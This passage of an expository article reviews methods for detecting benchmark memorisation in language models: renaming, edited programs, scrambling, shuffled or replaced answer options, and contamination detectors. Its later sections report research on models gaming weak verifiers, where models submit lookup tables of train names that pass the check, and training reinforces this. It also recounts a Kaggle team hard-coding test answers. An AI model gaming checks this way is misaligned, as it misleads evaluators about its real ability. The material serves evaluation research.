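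These models could also have seen the GitBug-Java bugs in training, though they are less likely to have seen copies of them than of the Defects4J bugs. According to the paper, the models' training data ran until October or November 2023, after developers had fixed the GitBug-Java bugs. The comparison did not cover the four open models, including those with the largest losses on Defects4J.

### Renaming alone and with other edits

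Both studies involve renaming, so it matters how much of the loss came from the names. De Koning and colleagues tested whether particular edits, alone or combined, were associated with larger drops. Nesting an "else if" had the most consistent effect, which was significant for both Claude and GPT-4o. Renaming alone had a significant effect only for Gemma. For the other models, it had one only in combination with other edits, for example when GPT-4o mini was given renamed parameters and "i++" rewritten as "i += 1".

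They conclude that renaming seldom does harm alone but adds to the harm from structural edits. Their effect sizes support the first claim better than the second. On their measure, 0.5 means the edits made no difference, and lower values mean more damage. The value was 0.41 for Claude and 0.44 for GPT-4o, both with the nested "if" alone and with renamed parameters added.

The results for individual edits are tentative for two other reasons. First, nine kinds of edit can form 129 combinations of up to three, so if the researchers tested them all, a 5% threshold would produce about six significant results per model by chance. No model had more than six. Claude's six are harder to dismiss because they all involved the nested "if" and passed a 1% threshold. Second, the researchers applied each edit wherever it fitted, so a function with many nested "if" edits began with many "else if" branches.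 Such a function may be harder to repair consistently whether or not it is edited.

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska tested renaming separately from other edits, again with random names. Across six models and two benchmarks, renaming changed accuracy by between −6 and +3 points, and no other edit changed it by more than 8 points. Renaming could still change a model's answer on an individual program. One model, SemCoder, correctly predicted the output of a short function and gave sound reasoning, but predicted the wrong output after the variable "arr" was renamed "eAJMfVcq".

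A later version of the paper added commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, and reports drops of up to 70% for the strongest of them. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 also had the highest accuracy on the original programs, and human experts judged their reasoning the soundest. If drops this large occur in models that reason well, a large drop is poor evidence that a model has retrieved its answers.

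Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also noticed that the small models' predictions were slightly more stable on CRUXEval than on the other benchmark, LiveCodeBench. They suggest the models may have seen CRUXEval in training and already known the outputs. De Koning and colleagues, by contrast, treat instability as the sign of exposure. Both could be right, but then stability alone would be weak evidence for or against exposure.

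### Negative log-likelihood as a second signal

To strengthen their case, De Koning and colleagues combined the drops with the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the original code. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The NLL of the token that actually follows is

NLL = −log(probability of that token, given the text before it)

With natural logarithms, a token to which the model assigned a probability of 0.9 has an NLL of 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.01 has an NLL of 4.6. A low average means that the model predicted the text well, perhaps because the text was in its training data.

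Computing negative log-likelihood (NLL) requires access to the model's probabilities, so the researchers could compute it only for the four open models. They averaged the NLL over the whole Java file containing each bug, ranked the bugs for each model and divided them into five equal groups. In all four models, the group with the lowest NLL had the largest average drop. For Gemma, many of the most familiar bugs came from the older projects Lang and Math, where the drops were also large. This is what one would expect if the models had stored the older, more widely copied code and the edits had interfered with recall.

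However, the relationship is weak and does not hold across the whole range of NLL. For Gemma, Mistral and StarCoder2, the drops grew again among the bugs with the highest NLL. De Koning and colleagues attribute this to the models' uncertainty about unfamiliar code. They calculated correlations only for the half of the bugs with the lowest NLL, where this reversal does not appear.

| Model | Correlation | p-value | Share of variation in ranks |
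|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.30 | 0.001 | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.047 | 3% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.22 | 0.049 | 5% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 0.40 | 0.080 | 16% |

Only Gemma's result would survive a correction for four tests.

A model can assign a low NLL to a file it has never seen. A line such as "for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)" appears in countless programs, so a model will assign most of it a high probability even in a new program. De Koning and colleagues acknowledge that NLL also tracks how natural code is. They reply that they computed it on the original code, so the edits could not have affected it. But ordinary code may still both have a lower NLL and be easier to repair.

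If so, the correlation could arise without any memorization. Suppose that edits make a model lose a quarter of its successes on every bug. Its success rate on a bug in ordinary code would fall from 80% to 60%, a drop of 20 points, while its rate on a bug in unusual code would fall from 20% to 15%, a drop of 5. The bug in ordinary code, which has the lower NLL, would show the larger drop only because the model had more successes to lose. In the actual results, the largest drops were on the bugs that the models originally fixed most often. Measuring NLL over the whole file is also a weakness because a model may predict a file well without having stored the fix for its bug.

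A better test would match old bugs with bugs from after the training cutoff that have the same NLL and the same original success rate. If the edits still lowered the success rate more on the old bugs, ease of repair could not explain the difference.

### Changing what the program does

In *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025) tested models on programs they could not have seen. They gave models a program and an input and asked for the output. Then they made one small edit that changed the correct answer, such as replacing "<" with "<=", and asked again. In the price example, that edit makes the function return 8 instead of 3, because the price of 5 now counts. A model that still answers 3 makes an old-answer error, which Yang and colleagues call a reversion. From the possible edits to each program, they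 chose one that kept the executed lines as similar as possible, so that the new version would be about equally hard.

The tests used three kinds of program. GPT-4o wrote the first, which perform common list operations such as sorting and searching. A generator assembled the second at random from basic list operations. The third came from LeetCode programming contests, with 184 problems from May to August 2023, before every model's training cutoff, and 190 from August 2024 onwards, after all the cutoffs. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after the change for three of the ten models.

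| Programs | DeepSeek-Coder 33B | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common list functions | 91.7 → 37.3 | 100 → 80.1 | 100 → 99.9 |
| Randomly generated functions | 45.8 → 45.5 | 91.3 → 93.5 | 98.7 → 98.5 |
| LeetCode, before the cutoffs | 46.8 → 24.0 | 91.2 → 77.9 | 99.9 → 99.9 |
| LeetCode, after the cutoffs | 34.5 → 25.5 | 89.4 → 79.6 | 99.8 → 99.9 |

The last two rows provide the fresh-item control that the Defects4J studies lacked. DeepSeek-Coder lost 22.8 points on problems old enough for it to have seen and 9.0 on newer ones it could not have seen. About 14 points of its drop therefore depend on the age of the problems, most likely because of memorization. GPT-4o lost 13.3 points on the old problems and 9.8 on the new ones. About three-quarters of its drop therefore remains on problems it had never seen, so a tester without the control could have blamed too much of the drop on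 memorization. With fewer than 200 problems in each set, the other 3.5 points could easily be chance.

Errors in which a model gives the original program's output for the changed program follow the same pattern. As a baseline, Yang and colleagues also counted how often a model given the original program predicted the changed program's output, which indicates how often such matches occur by ordinary error. On the old LeetCode problems, DeepSeek-Coder gave the original output for 29.8% of the changed programs, against a baseline of 10.6%. On the new problems, the figures were 16.0% and 12.8%, so the gap shrank from 19.2 points to 3.2. GPT-4o's gap shrank from about 11 points to 5.

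Some excess remains on problems the models had not seen, and Yang and colleagues suggest that new contest solutions still contain common programming patterns. A model may predict what a familiar kind of loop usually does without accounting for the changed symbol. This approach works on most programs, including new ones, so it is a learned function, though a fragile one.

Names may also contribute to the old answers. A function called "binary_search" keeps that name after the edit, although it may no longer search correctly, and a model that relies on the name will give the old answer. DeepSeek-Coder gave the old answer for 54% of the changed list functions. Old answers were rare for every model in the randomly generated programs, which have uninformative names such as "f1" and "v1". Those programs are also unfamiliar in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the names.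 Renaming the common functions before changing them would isolate it.

In a second experiment, the models were given both versions of a program, with no mention of an edit, and chose the one they were more confident about. GPT-4o chose the original for 94% of the old LeetCode problems and 86% of the new ones, but for only 55% of the randomly generated programs, which is close to chance. Code can evidently seem familiar to a model without having been in its training data, which is another reason to be cautious about NLL.

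The three reasoning models in the study, QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost at most about 4 points on any set. This again does not show whether they had memorized some of the originals.

### Renaming against scrambling

Consistent renaming removes the meaning of the names but keeps the links between them, so a reader can still follow a value from one line to the next. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) compares consistent renaming with an edit that breaks those links. A decompiler turns a finished program back into readable code. The original names are usually gone by then, so it fills in labels such as "param_1" and "iVar1", and a language model can suggest better ones. Asjad wanted to know whether those suggestions come from analysing the code or from what the model already knows.

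The models received each function in three forms:

- In the intact form, the decompiler's labels stayed as they were.
- Consistent renaming swapped the labels around, with the same replacement at every occurrence. The code still made sense, but hints such as the "i" for integer in "iVar1" no longer matched the variables.
- Scrambling drew a new label at random for each occurrence, so a loop might set one variable, test another and increase a third.

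Asjad checked what each edit removed by counting how many pairs of variable occurrences that shared a label before the edit still shared one afterward. All of them did after consistent renaming, and about 19% did after scrambling, which is close to chance. Scrambling left the operations, loops, branches and constants in place, so it destroyed only part of the program's structure.

The test used 25 textbook functions and 20 unpublished functions that Asjad wrote for the study, which the models could not have memorized. The score measures how similar in meaning the suggested names are to the real ones. Unrelated names from the same model score about 0.22 to 0.26, and good synonyms about 0.43.

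| Functions | Model | Score, intact code | Chance level | Score lost to scrambling (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.367 | 0.257 | −0.008 (−0.053 to 0.043) |
| Textbook | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.392 | 0.255 | −0.011 (−0.081 to 0.057) |
| New | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.309 | 0.237 | −0.001 (−0.034 to 0.030) |
| New | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.328 | 0.223 | 0.008 (−0.030 to 0.042) |

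Both models suggested better names than chance, and neither consistent renaming nor scrambling measurably lowered their scores. For a function that counts vowels, Claude suggested "vowel_count", "index" and "current_char" even when the references were scrambled. The suggestions stayed just as readable, so a user could not tell from them that the code had become incoherent.

The models did equally well on scrambled versions of the new functions, which they had never seen, so recognising stored programs from their general shape cannot be the general explanation. The textbook functions alone would have left that possibility open. The models may have inferred names from the surviving operations, such as "count" for a number that keeps increasing, or they may have relied on names that programmers commonly use. Asjad could not distinguish between these possibilities, but either method works on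 new code and is therefore a learned function.

The links between variables may still be useful to the models despite this result. On the new functions, Claude scored only 0.072 above chance, and the interval allows for a loss of 0.030, about 40% of that advantage. Asjad claims only that the study could detect effects of 0.056 or more, because a repeat of the experiment was less precise than the original run.

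Asjad's first attempt at scrambling was a consistent renaming, which left every link between the variables intact. A full draft of the paper nevertheless reported the results as if the links had been removed. Asjad found the mistake only after an outside reader's comments, by measuring how many links the edit had broken.

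## Reordering and replacing answer options

In a multiple-choice test, a tester can edit the answer options without changing the question. In the pencil problem, a tester can move 39 from B to D, or replace 39 with "None of the other answers". Some testers reorder the options to check whether accuracy falls, and others to check which order the model assigns the highest probability.

### Accuracy after a shuffle

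If a tester shuffles four options at random, a model that has stored only the letter of each answer will drop from a perfect score to about 25%, because the correct answer keeps its original letter a quarter of the time. A model that has stored the text of each answer would keep its perfect score.

Accuracy can also fall because of position bias, a preference for certain letters or places in the list regardless of what the options contain. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly wherever the right option is placed, and picks A for the other 40. If the right answers to those 40 are spread evenly over four letters, 10 of them are at A, and the model scores 70. Moving every right answer to A would raise the score to 100, and moving them all to B would lower it to 60.

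When the right answers are spread evenly across the options, shuffling the options at random leaves this model's expected score at 70. The expected score falls only if the right answers originally favoured A, or if the tester keeps only the 70 questions that the model answered correctly the first time. In the second case, the model still gets the 60 it knows right but only about a quarter of its 10 lucky guesses, so its score falls by about 11% even though it has stored no answers.

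*Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023) reported that reordering answer options produced performance gaps of roughly 13% to 75%. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) traced much of the models' bias toward certain options to the letters labeling them. The bias usually shrank when the models chose between options without letters, though some preference for certain positions remained and varied between models.

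Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured the bias in newer models. They put the right answer to every MMLU question at A, then B, then C, then D, and compared the four scores. The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest scores, in percentage points.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Told to think step by step |
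|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

The 57-point gap appeared only with the worked examples, whose correct answers may have fallen on some letters more often than others. Models that reason at length before answering had almost no bias in English, but the bias was often larger in other languages. GPT-5.2, for example, had a 21-point gap in Chinese.

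This design also distinguishes position bias from stored answer letters. A model that had stored only the letters would score about 25% in all four runs, so the gap between its scores would be small.

Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation*, tested two models on six medical datasets and found that shuffling the answer options barely changed average accuracy. DeepSeek V3 averaged 66.7% with the published order and 67.0% after a shuffle, and Qwen2.5-7B went from 47.1% to 47.8%. Scores on single datasets moved by up to 2 points, but repeated runs varied by similar amounts. These results rule out memorized answer letters as the main source of the scores, but the models could still have memorized the answer texts or have a position bias whose gains and losses cancel.

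Many individual answers can change while the total score stays the same. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared original and shuffled questions from the American law-school admission test. Results changed on 0.5% to 6.2% of 1,037 questions for the leading models and on 25% to 30% for small models. In the small models, about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. A tester who rechecked only the questions a model first got right would see the losses but not the gains.

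Shuffling the options does make some tests harder. *SATA-BENCH* (2025) uses questions with several right answers, all of which the model must select, and lists the options in a fixed order. Shuffling them lowered the scores of all three models tested. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest drop, 24 points in the share of questions it answered exactly right. The paper attributes the drops to reliance on the usual order, but the experiment included no unseen questions to show whether memorization contributed.

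Students seem to cope well with shuffled options. Ene and Webb (2019), in *A tale of two test setups*, analysed a standard electricity and magnetism test taken by 3,480 students at Texas A&M University. One online platform randomised the options for nine questions, while another kept them fixed. Another nine questions had fixed options on both platforms, as a control. Among students who spent a plausible amount of time on the test, randomising the options had no detectable effect on scores.

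Ene and Webb had expected any effect to come from guessers, who they assumed would favour the first few options. Students who scored 7 or less out of 30 did choose options differently from the rest. Removing the implausibly fast attempts also removed many likely guessers, so the finding mainly describes students who read the questions. A language model that loses accuracy after a shuffle therefore differs from most of these students, though it may resemble the ones who guess.

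### The most probable order

A model can recognise a published question even if shuffling doesn't change its answer. Ni, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need*, proposed a test that ignores the answer and uses the model's probabilities:

1. Write out the question with its options in every possible order. Four options have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders.
2. For each order, add up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to the successive tokens.
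3. Flag the item if the published order has the highest total.

The total is the log-likelihood, so a flag means that the published order is the most probable of the 24 under the model. If the model has no reason to prefer any order, the published one will come first by chance in 1 of 24 cases, or about 4%. This chance rate is 17% with three options and 0.8% with five.

*AnesSuite* (2025) applied the method to 500 questions from its own anaesthesiology benchmark. The method flagged roughly 10% of them for most models and somewhat more for the Qwen and Yi families. The paper compared this with a chance rate of 4% and concluded that leakage was low. If 4% is the true false-alarm rate and the method catches every leaked question, a 10% flag rate means that about 6% of the questions had leaked. But there may have been no leakage if the method also flags 10% of questions that a model has never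 seen.

Answer options often have a natural order, which the chance rate does not account for. The options in the pencil problem are 12, 39, 48 and 51, in rising order, as in many exams. One MMLU question asks for the name of an unborn animal that has developed its basic structure, and lists a zygote, a blastocyst, an embryo and a fetus, in order of development. A model that has learned how exam writers sort numbers, or how embryos develop, may give the published order the highest probability without having seen the question.

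Ni and colleagues tested the method on models they had deliberately trained on benchmark questions. They took 1,000 questions from MMLU and trained Llama 2 7B on 500 of them, then did the same with Qwen2 7B and CMMLU, a similar Chinese benchmark. The table shows the hit and false-alarm rates implied by their results, in percent.

| Passes over the questions | MMLU, hits | MMLU, false alarms | CMMLU, hits | CMMLU, false alarms |
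|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 20 | 26 | 6 |
| 3 | 93 | 18 | 82 | 5 |
| 10 | 97 | 15 | 100 | 5 |

False alarms were close to the chance rate on CMMLU but about four times as common on MMLU. Ni and colleagues suspect that CMMLU's options were shuffled, perhaps by its developers. That would explain the low rate, because a shuffled order rarely matches the natural one. Some of the false alarms on MMLU could also be correct detections, since Llama 2 may have seen those questions before the experiment.

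The method can miss a leak if the training data contained the options in another order. Ni and colleagues therefore added a version that flags any order whose probability stands out from the rest. At their strictest threshold, it caught 87% of the planted MMLU questions after ten passes, with a 26% false-alarm rate. After one pass, it caught 29% with a 27% false-alarm rate, so it flagged planted questions only slightly more often than clean ones.

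Comparing models on the same questions avoids part of the natural-order problem. On CMB, a Chinese medical benchmark with five options per question, the original method flagged 42% of the items for Qwen2-72B. Flag rates for the Qwen family were almost ten times those of other models. A natural order among the options should affect the other models too, so it is unlikely to explain a difference this large. It could explain smaller differences, because more capable models may be better at recognising such orders.

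### Comparing detectors on planted leaks

Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, compared this method with three others. Like the ConStat experiments, theirs used models with a known training history. For each of four small models, they chose 600 questions that the model answered wrongly and to whose text it assigned unusually low probability, to reduce the chance that they were already in its training data. They trained the model on 300 of them for ten passes and ran every detector on all 600. They did this separately for MMLU and HellaSwag.

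Besides the full 24-order method, they tried a version that needs less computation. It compares only pairs of options and flags the item if the first two, in their published order, are the most probable pair. Another detector asks the model to continue the question and flags the item if the model reproduces at least one option almost word for word. The last detector keeps only the final seven words of the question and checks whether the model still answers correctly.

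The table gives the range over the four models, in percent, calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Detector | MMLU, hits | MMLU, false alarms | HellaSwag, hits | HellaSwag, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 orders | 87–99 | 24–36 | 67–97 | 5 |
| Pairs of options | 99–100 | 30–40 | 85–100 | 7–12 |
| Reproducing an option | 98–100 | 25–41 | 92–100 | 0 |
| Last seven words | 41–71 | 21–37 | 62–90 | 41–64 |

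The 24-order method again raised far more false alarms than expected by chance on MMLU, but not on HellaSwag, whose options are alternative endings to a passage and seldom have a natural order. Hidayat and colleagues attribute some of the false alarms to stock options, such as "True; False" or the "Wrong, Not wrong" combinations in MMLU's questions about moral scenarios. A model that has seen such options in other questions can predict them in a new one. Earlier exposure to MMLU remains possible, even though the questions were selected for being surprising.

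A flag is therefore much stronger evidence of a leak on HellaSwag than on MMLU. For Qwen2.5-7B, the likelihood ratio is 88/36, or about 2.4, on MMLU and 67/5, or about 13, on HellaSwag. If 10% of the questions had leaked, a flagged question would have a 21% chance of being leaked on MMLU and a 60% chance on HellaSwag. A tester could estimate the false-alarm rate directly by writing new questions and answer options in the style of the benchmark and running the detector on them.

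Even a correct flag shows only that the model has seen the text, not that it has stored the answer. A lookup table would answer nearly all flagged questions correctly. When Hidayat and colleagues ran the option-reproducing detector on all of MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 51% of its flagged questions correctly, and Qwen2.5-7B 64%.

### Replacing the right answer

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, proposed replacing the right answer with "None of the other answers". In the pencil problem, the options become 12, "None of the other answers", 48 and 51. They reasoned that a model has to rule out the other three options, because nothing connects the new answer with the question and so the model cannot retrieve it from memory. However, a model that had stored only the letter B would pass this test if the replacement stayed at B.

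They tested 16 models on MMLU and on UNED-Access 2024, a set of university-entrance questions that has never been public. UNED-Access 2024 serves as a control because the models are unlikely to have seen its questions in training. The table gives percent accuracy on the English versions before and after the replacement.

| Model | MMLU (public) | UNED-Access 2024 (unpublished) |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89 → 65 | 92 → 77 |
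| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72 → 60 | 60 → 54 |
| GPT-4o | 84 → 58 | 85 → 69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 → 40 | 87 → 53 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78 → 30 | 75 → 41 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66 → 9 | 72 → 14 |

On average, the models lost 57% of their accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the unpublished questions, so most of the loss occurs even without exposure to the test. The gap is larger for the better models. GPT-4o, for example, lost 26 points on MMLU and 16 on the unpublished set. The extra 10 points may reflect memorization, or differences in subject and wording between the two tests.

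Sánchez Salido and colleagues also report larger losses in each test's original language than in translation, and take this as a further sign of contamination. However, their average losses were slightly smaller in the original language. MMLU showed a loss of 56.9% in the original English and 58.4% in Spanish, while UNED-Access showed 49.8% in the original Spanish and 50.2% in English.

GPT-3.5 scored 9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so neither ignorance nor the lack of a stored answer can explain the result. The model must be avoiding the new option, "none of the others". Sánchez Salido and colleagues point out that exams often include this option but seldom make it the right answer, so a model may have learned to reject it as a general habit from many exams, rather than by storing the answer to one question.

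Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the same replacement to questions from MedQA, a medical benchmark. A clinician checked 100 edited questions, and the researchers kept the 68 in which "None of the other answers" was clearly right. All six models wrote out their reasoning, and all did worse:

- DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84% and o3-mini from 96% to 79%.
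- GPT-4o fell from 88% to 62%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 93% to 59% and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 85% to 49%.
- Llama 3.3 70B fell from 81% to 43%.

With so few questions, the smallest drop amounts to six answers, and its 95% interval runs from 3 to 19 points. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should score the same on both versions because both require the same clinical reasoning. They did not test unpublished questions or doctors, so their results don't separate the effect of memorization from that of the format.

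### Whether "none of the others" is simply harder

Someone who only half remembers an answer can often recognise it in a list, but when it is replaced with "none of the others", they must be confident enough to reject every alternative. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, cite an experiment in which students' average score fell from 0.614 to 0.418, a relative loss of 32%, when "none of the above" was the right answer.

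Tam and colleagues found similar losses in language models. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 90.8% to 65.7% on MMLU questions, a relative loss of 28%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 90.1% to 60.3%, a loss of 33%. The comparison is rough because the students answered different questions, but it suggests that memorization explains little of the loss in these two models. When "none of the above" replaced a wrong option instead, the 28 models tested scored close to their usual level, so the presence of the phrase alone did not cause the losses.

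The loss also depended on the subject, at 18% in college mathematics and 66% in business ethics. In mathematics, a model can calculate 39, find that 39 is missing and choose "none of the above". Many questions in ethics or medicine ask for the best of several options, so a model has to compare them. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) suggests that models often pick whichever option seems least wrong. This method works on new questions, so it is a learned function, but it fails when every remaining option is wrong.

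In some questions, the replacement leaves another defensible answer. Without "a fetus" as an option in the embryology question, "an embryo" becomes a reasonable choice. Tam and colleagues judged the replacement suitable for an average of 73% of MMLU's science and technology questions, but only 50% of those in the social sciences. Bedi and colleagues kept 68 of their 100 questions. Sánchez Salido and colleagues removed only questions whose existing options conflicted with the new one, which left 13,346 of about 14,000. Some of the errors they counted may therefore be reasonable answers to flawed questions.

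Tam and colleagues also tested whether models could learn to handle the format. They trained Llama 3 8B on pairs of right and wrong responses, some to questions with "none of the above" among the options. When "none of the above" was the right answer, the model's accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% on MMLU, while its score on ordinary questions hardly changed. On GPQA, a harder science benchmark outside the training data, accuracy when "none of the above" was right rose from 18.2% to 38.9%. Part of the gain came from the model choosing that option more often. When "none of the above" was a wrong option on MMLU, its accuracy fell from 64.1% to 54.7%.

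## Submitted work that is literally a table

Most of the tests above give a language model an edited question and check its answer. If that answer is wrong, the model may have stored the original, or it may have misread the edited version. Some tasks avoid this ambiguity because the answer is itself a rule or a program. A tester can run the submitted program on edited inputs without using the model again. The program does the same thing every time, so the tester can trace a failure to a particular line, such as one that contains a stored name.

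### One answer, two sets of names

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind, called Isomorphic Perturbation Testing. They applied it to rule induction, which means finding a general rule behind labelled examples. Each problem describes some trains and their cars, and lists which trains go east and which go west. The model must write a short logical rule that picks out the eastbound trains.

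In the paper's example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A model could submit either of these answers:

- A train is eastbound if it carries a red car.
- train0 is eastbound.

An ordinary checker requires that every eastbound train follows from the answer and that no westbound train does. Both answers pass. The first also works for new trains, but the second is a lookup table with one row.

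The test then renames the trains and cars without changing their properties, so t1 now has the red car and goes east, and t2 has the blue car and goes west. The two tasks are isomorphic, like the versions of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

| Submitted answer | Original task | Renamed task |
|---|---|---|
| Eastbound if it carries a red car | Picks out train0; passes | Picks out t1; passes |
| train0 is eastbound | Picks out train0; passes | Picks out no train; fails |

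The model answers only once, for the original task, and the checker applies that answer to both tasks. If the answer passes the first check and fails the second, Helff and colleagues count it as a shortcut.

A learned rule cannot produce a false positive in this test just because it is fragile. A rule that uses only properties such as colour must give the same result on both tasks, because each train in one task has a counterpart in the other with the same properties. An answer that fails only after the renaming must therefore depend on a name.

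This holds only if the tester renames the right things. In one problem, GPT-5 wrote a rule that looked general, but its condition listed particular cars, which identified the eastbound trains just as well as the trains' own names would have. The rule would still have passed if the tester had renamed only the trains. The colours have to stay the same because the correct rule refers to them. If the red car became green, "carries a red car" would fail too.

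Benterki, Vain and colleagues (2026), in *ALBI*, rename the properties and relations instead. Three recent models, including GPT 5.4 Pro, solved all 30 of the paper's standard rule-induction problems, with a logic program checking each attempt and returning feedback. The names in such problems may hint at the rule, so the researchers anonymise them to test whether a model relies on the structure of the examples or on the words. That question is about the model, so the tester has to give it the renamed problem, and a failure could again come from a fragile learner.

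### Which models submitted tables

Helff and colleagues gave each model one attempt at each of 1,000 problems, which covered 20 levels of difficulty. The GPT-4 family and Mistral's Ministral models produced no shortcuts. GPT-5 mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and 84 at high effort. Together, all the models produced 40 shortcuts on the ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones.

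GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in its family, produced almost three-quarters of these shortcuts. The trend with difficulty remains when that model is excluded, with 4 shortcuts in the easier half and 128 in the harder half. These counts come from the paper's table, which differs slightly from its text.

The next table covers the 250 hardest problems. The last column is the sum of the first two, which is the score each model would have received if the checker had not renamed anything.

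| Model | Passed both checks (%) | Shortcuts (%) | Passed the ordinary check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50 | 0.4 | 50 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44 | 24 | 68 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23 | 7 | 30 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3 | 74 | 77 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 1 |

GPT-5 nano would have ranked first by a wide margin under the ordinary check alone, but it found a rule that still worked after renaming for only 3% of the problems.

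Helff and colleagues suggest that models may use some of their extra computation to find shortcuts. GPT-5 mini's results are consistent with this, but most of its gain was genuine. Over all 1,000 problems, raising the effort from low to high increased the number of answers that passed both checks from about 550 to 795, or roughly three additional rules for every additional table.

They also argue that the shortcuts come from models exploiting a weak checker, not from a failure of understanding. The test cannot establish this, because it examines only the answer and not how the model arrived at it. GPT-5 nano may well have understood that the task called for a rule, but on most of the hard problems it probably had no correct rule to submit, so a list of names was the only answer it could give that would pass.

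### Training with each checker

According to Helff and colleagues, the shortcuts come from reinforcement learning in which a program determines which attempts are rewarded. If the program accepts a list of names, training can reinforce such answers.

The comparison between models only partly supports this. Two Olmo 3 models trained this way, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, produced no shortcuts. Olmo 3.1, which had more of the same training, produced 13. OpenAI does not publish how it trains its models, so the researchers had to assume which of its models had this training. The Ministral models also had fewer chances to submit a working table, because between 39% and 53% of their answers were not valid logic programs.

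A controlled experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on the train problems for about 500 steps each. The copies differed only in the checker that set their reward, with one rewarded on the original tasks and the other on the renamed ones. The maximum reward was 10. Throughout both runs, the researchers tracked what the answers would have earned under each checker.

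With the ordinary checker, the rewards on the original and renamed tasks rose together until about step 250. After that, the reward on the original tasks kept rising while the reward on the renamed tasks levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. If every answer earned either 10 or nothing, that gap would mean about 35% of the answers were shortcuts. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed close to zero.

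This was one run with each checker, and chance can affect when a model starts to exploit a weak check. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with similar weaknesses and found that the timing varied substantially even between runs with identical settings. Step 250 is therefore not a reliable guide to other runs. The direction of the result is easier to trust, because a list of names earns no reward on the renamed tasks and so training should not reinforce it.

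The renaming checker does not rule out every kind of table. Suppose train0 has a short red car followed by a long blue one. An answer could contain a rule that a train is eastbound if it has exactly those two cars in that order, plus an equally complete rule for every other eastbound train. Renaming changes none of these properties, so the answer passes both checks as long as no westbound train fits any of the rules. It is a table keyed on attributes, and it passes for the same reason as a table that normalises its keys.

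New trains would expose the table. A train with a single red car should go east under the true rule, but matches none of the stored descriptions. The table would also be far longer than "carries a red car". The instructions ask for a minimal rule, but neither check measures length. The shortcut counts are therefore a lower bound on the number of tables, and a gap near zero shows only that the model did not rely on names.

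All these results come from a single benchmark about trains. Helff and colleagues leave open whether models take similar shortcuts in mathematics or causal reasoning, and whether larger models would behave the same way in training.

### A table with a real model behind it

A submitted program can also look up some answers and compute the rest. This happened in a contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet-adoption site, asked contestants to use pets' online listings to predict how quickly the pets would be adopted. It planned to turn the winning entries into tools to help shelters write better listings.

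The winning team, BestPetting, scored 0.912 out of a possible 1 and received $10,000. Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* reports that the team had obtained the test answers and built them into its program. Benjamin Minixhofer, an Austrian student who had finished sixth, found the stored answers nine months after the contest closed, while volunteering to help PetFinder.my use the winning entries. He calculated that without them the program would have scored 0.428 and placed about 100th. Kaggle disqualified the team.

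The program therefore contained a real model that was good enough to place in roughly the top hundred. How much a test with edited inputs would have revealed depends on how often the program used its table instead of the model. Andy Koh, the founder of PetFinder.my, wrote in the organisers' notice that the team had used only some of the stored answers, to keep its score "realistic". Vice reports that the program used them for one pet in ten, but that is hard to reconcile with the score.

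Suppose the looked-up pets were typical, their stored answers were correct, and the score rises in proportion to the share s of pets looked up. Then

expected score = 0.428 + s × (1 − 0.428)

If the program looked up one pet in ten, the score would be about 0.485. To reach 0.912, it would have to look up about 85%. At nine in ten, the formula gives 0.943, which is slightly too high but would fit if a few of the stored answers were wrong. The notice's "only some" fits any of these shares, so 85% is the best estimate, and the ratio in the press figure may be reversed.

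### What edited listings would have shown

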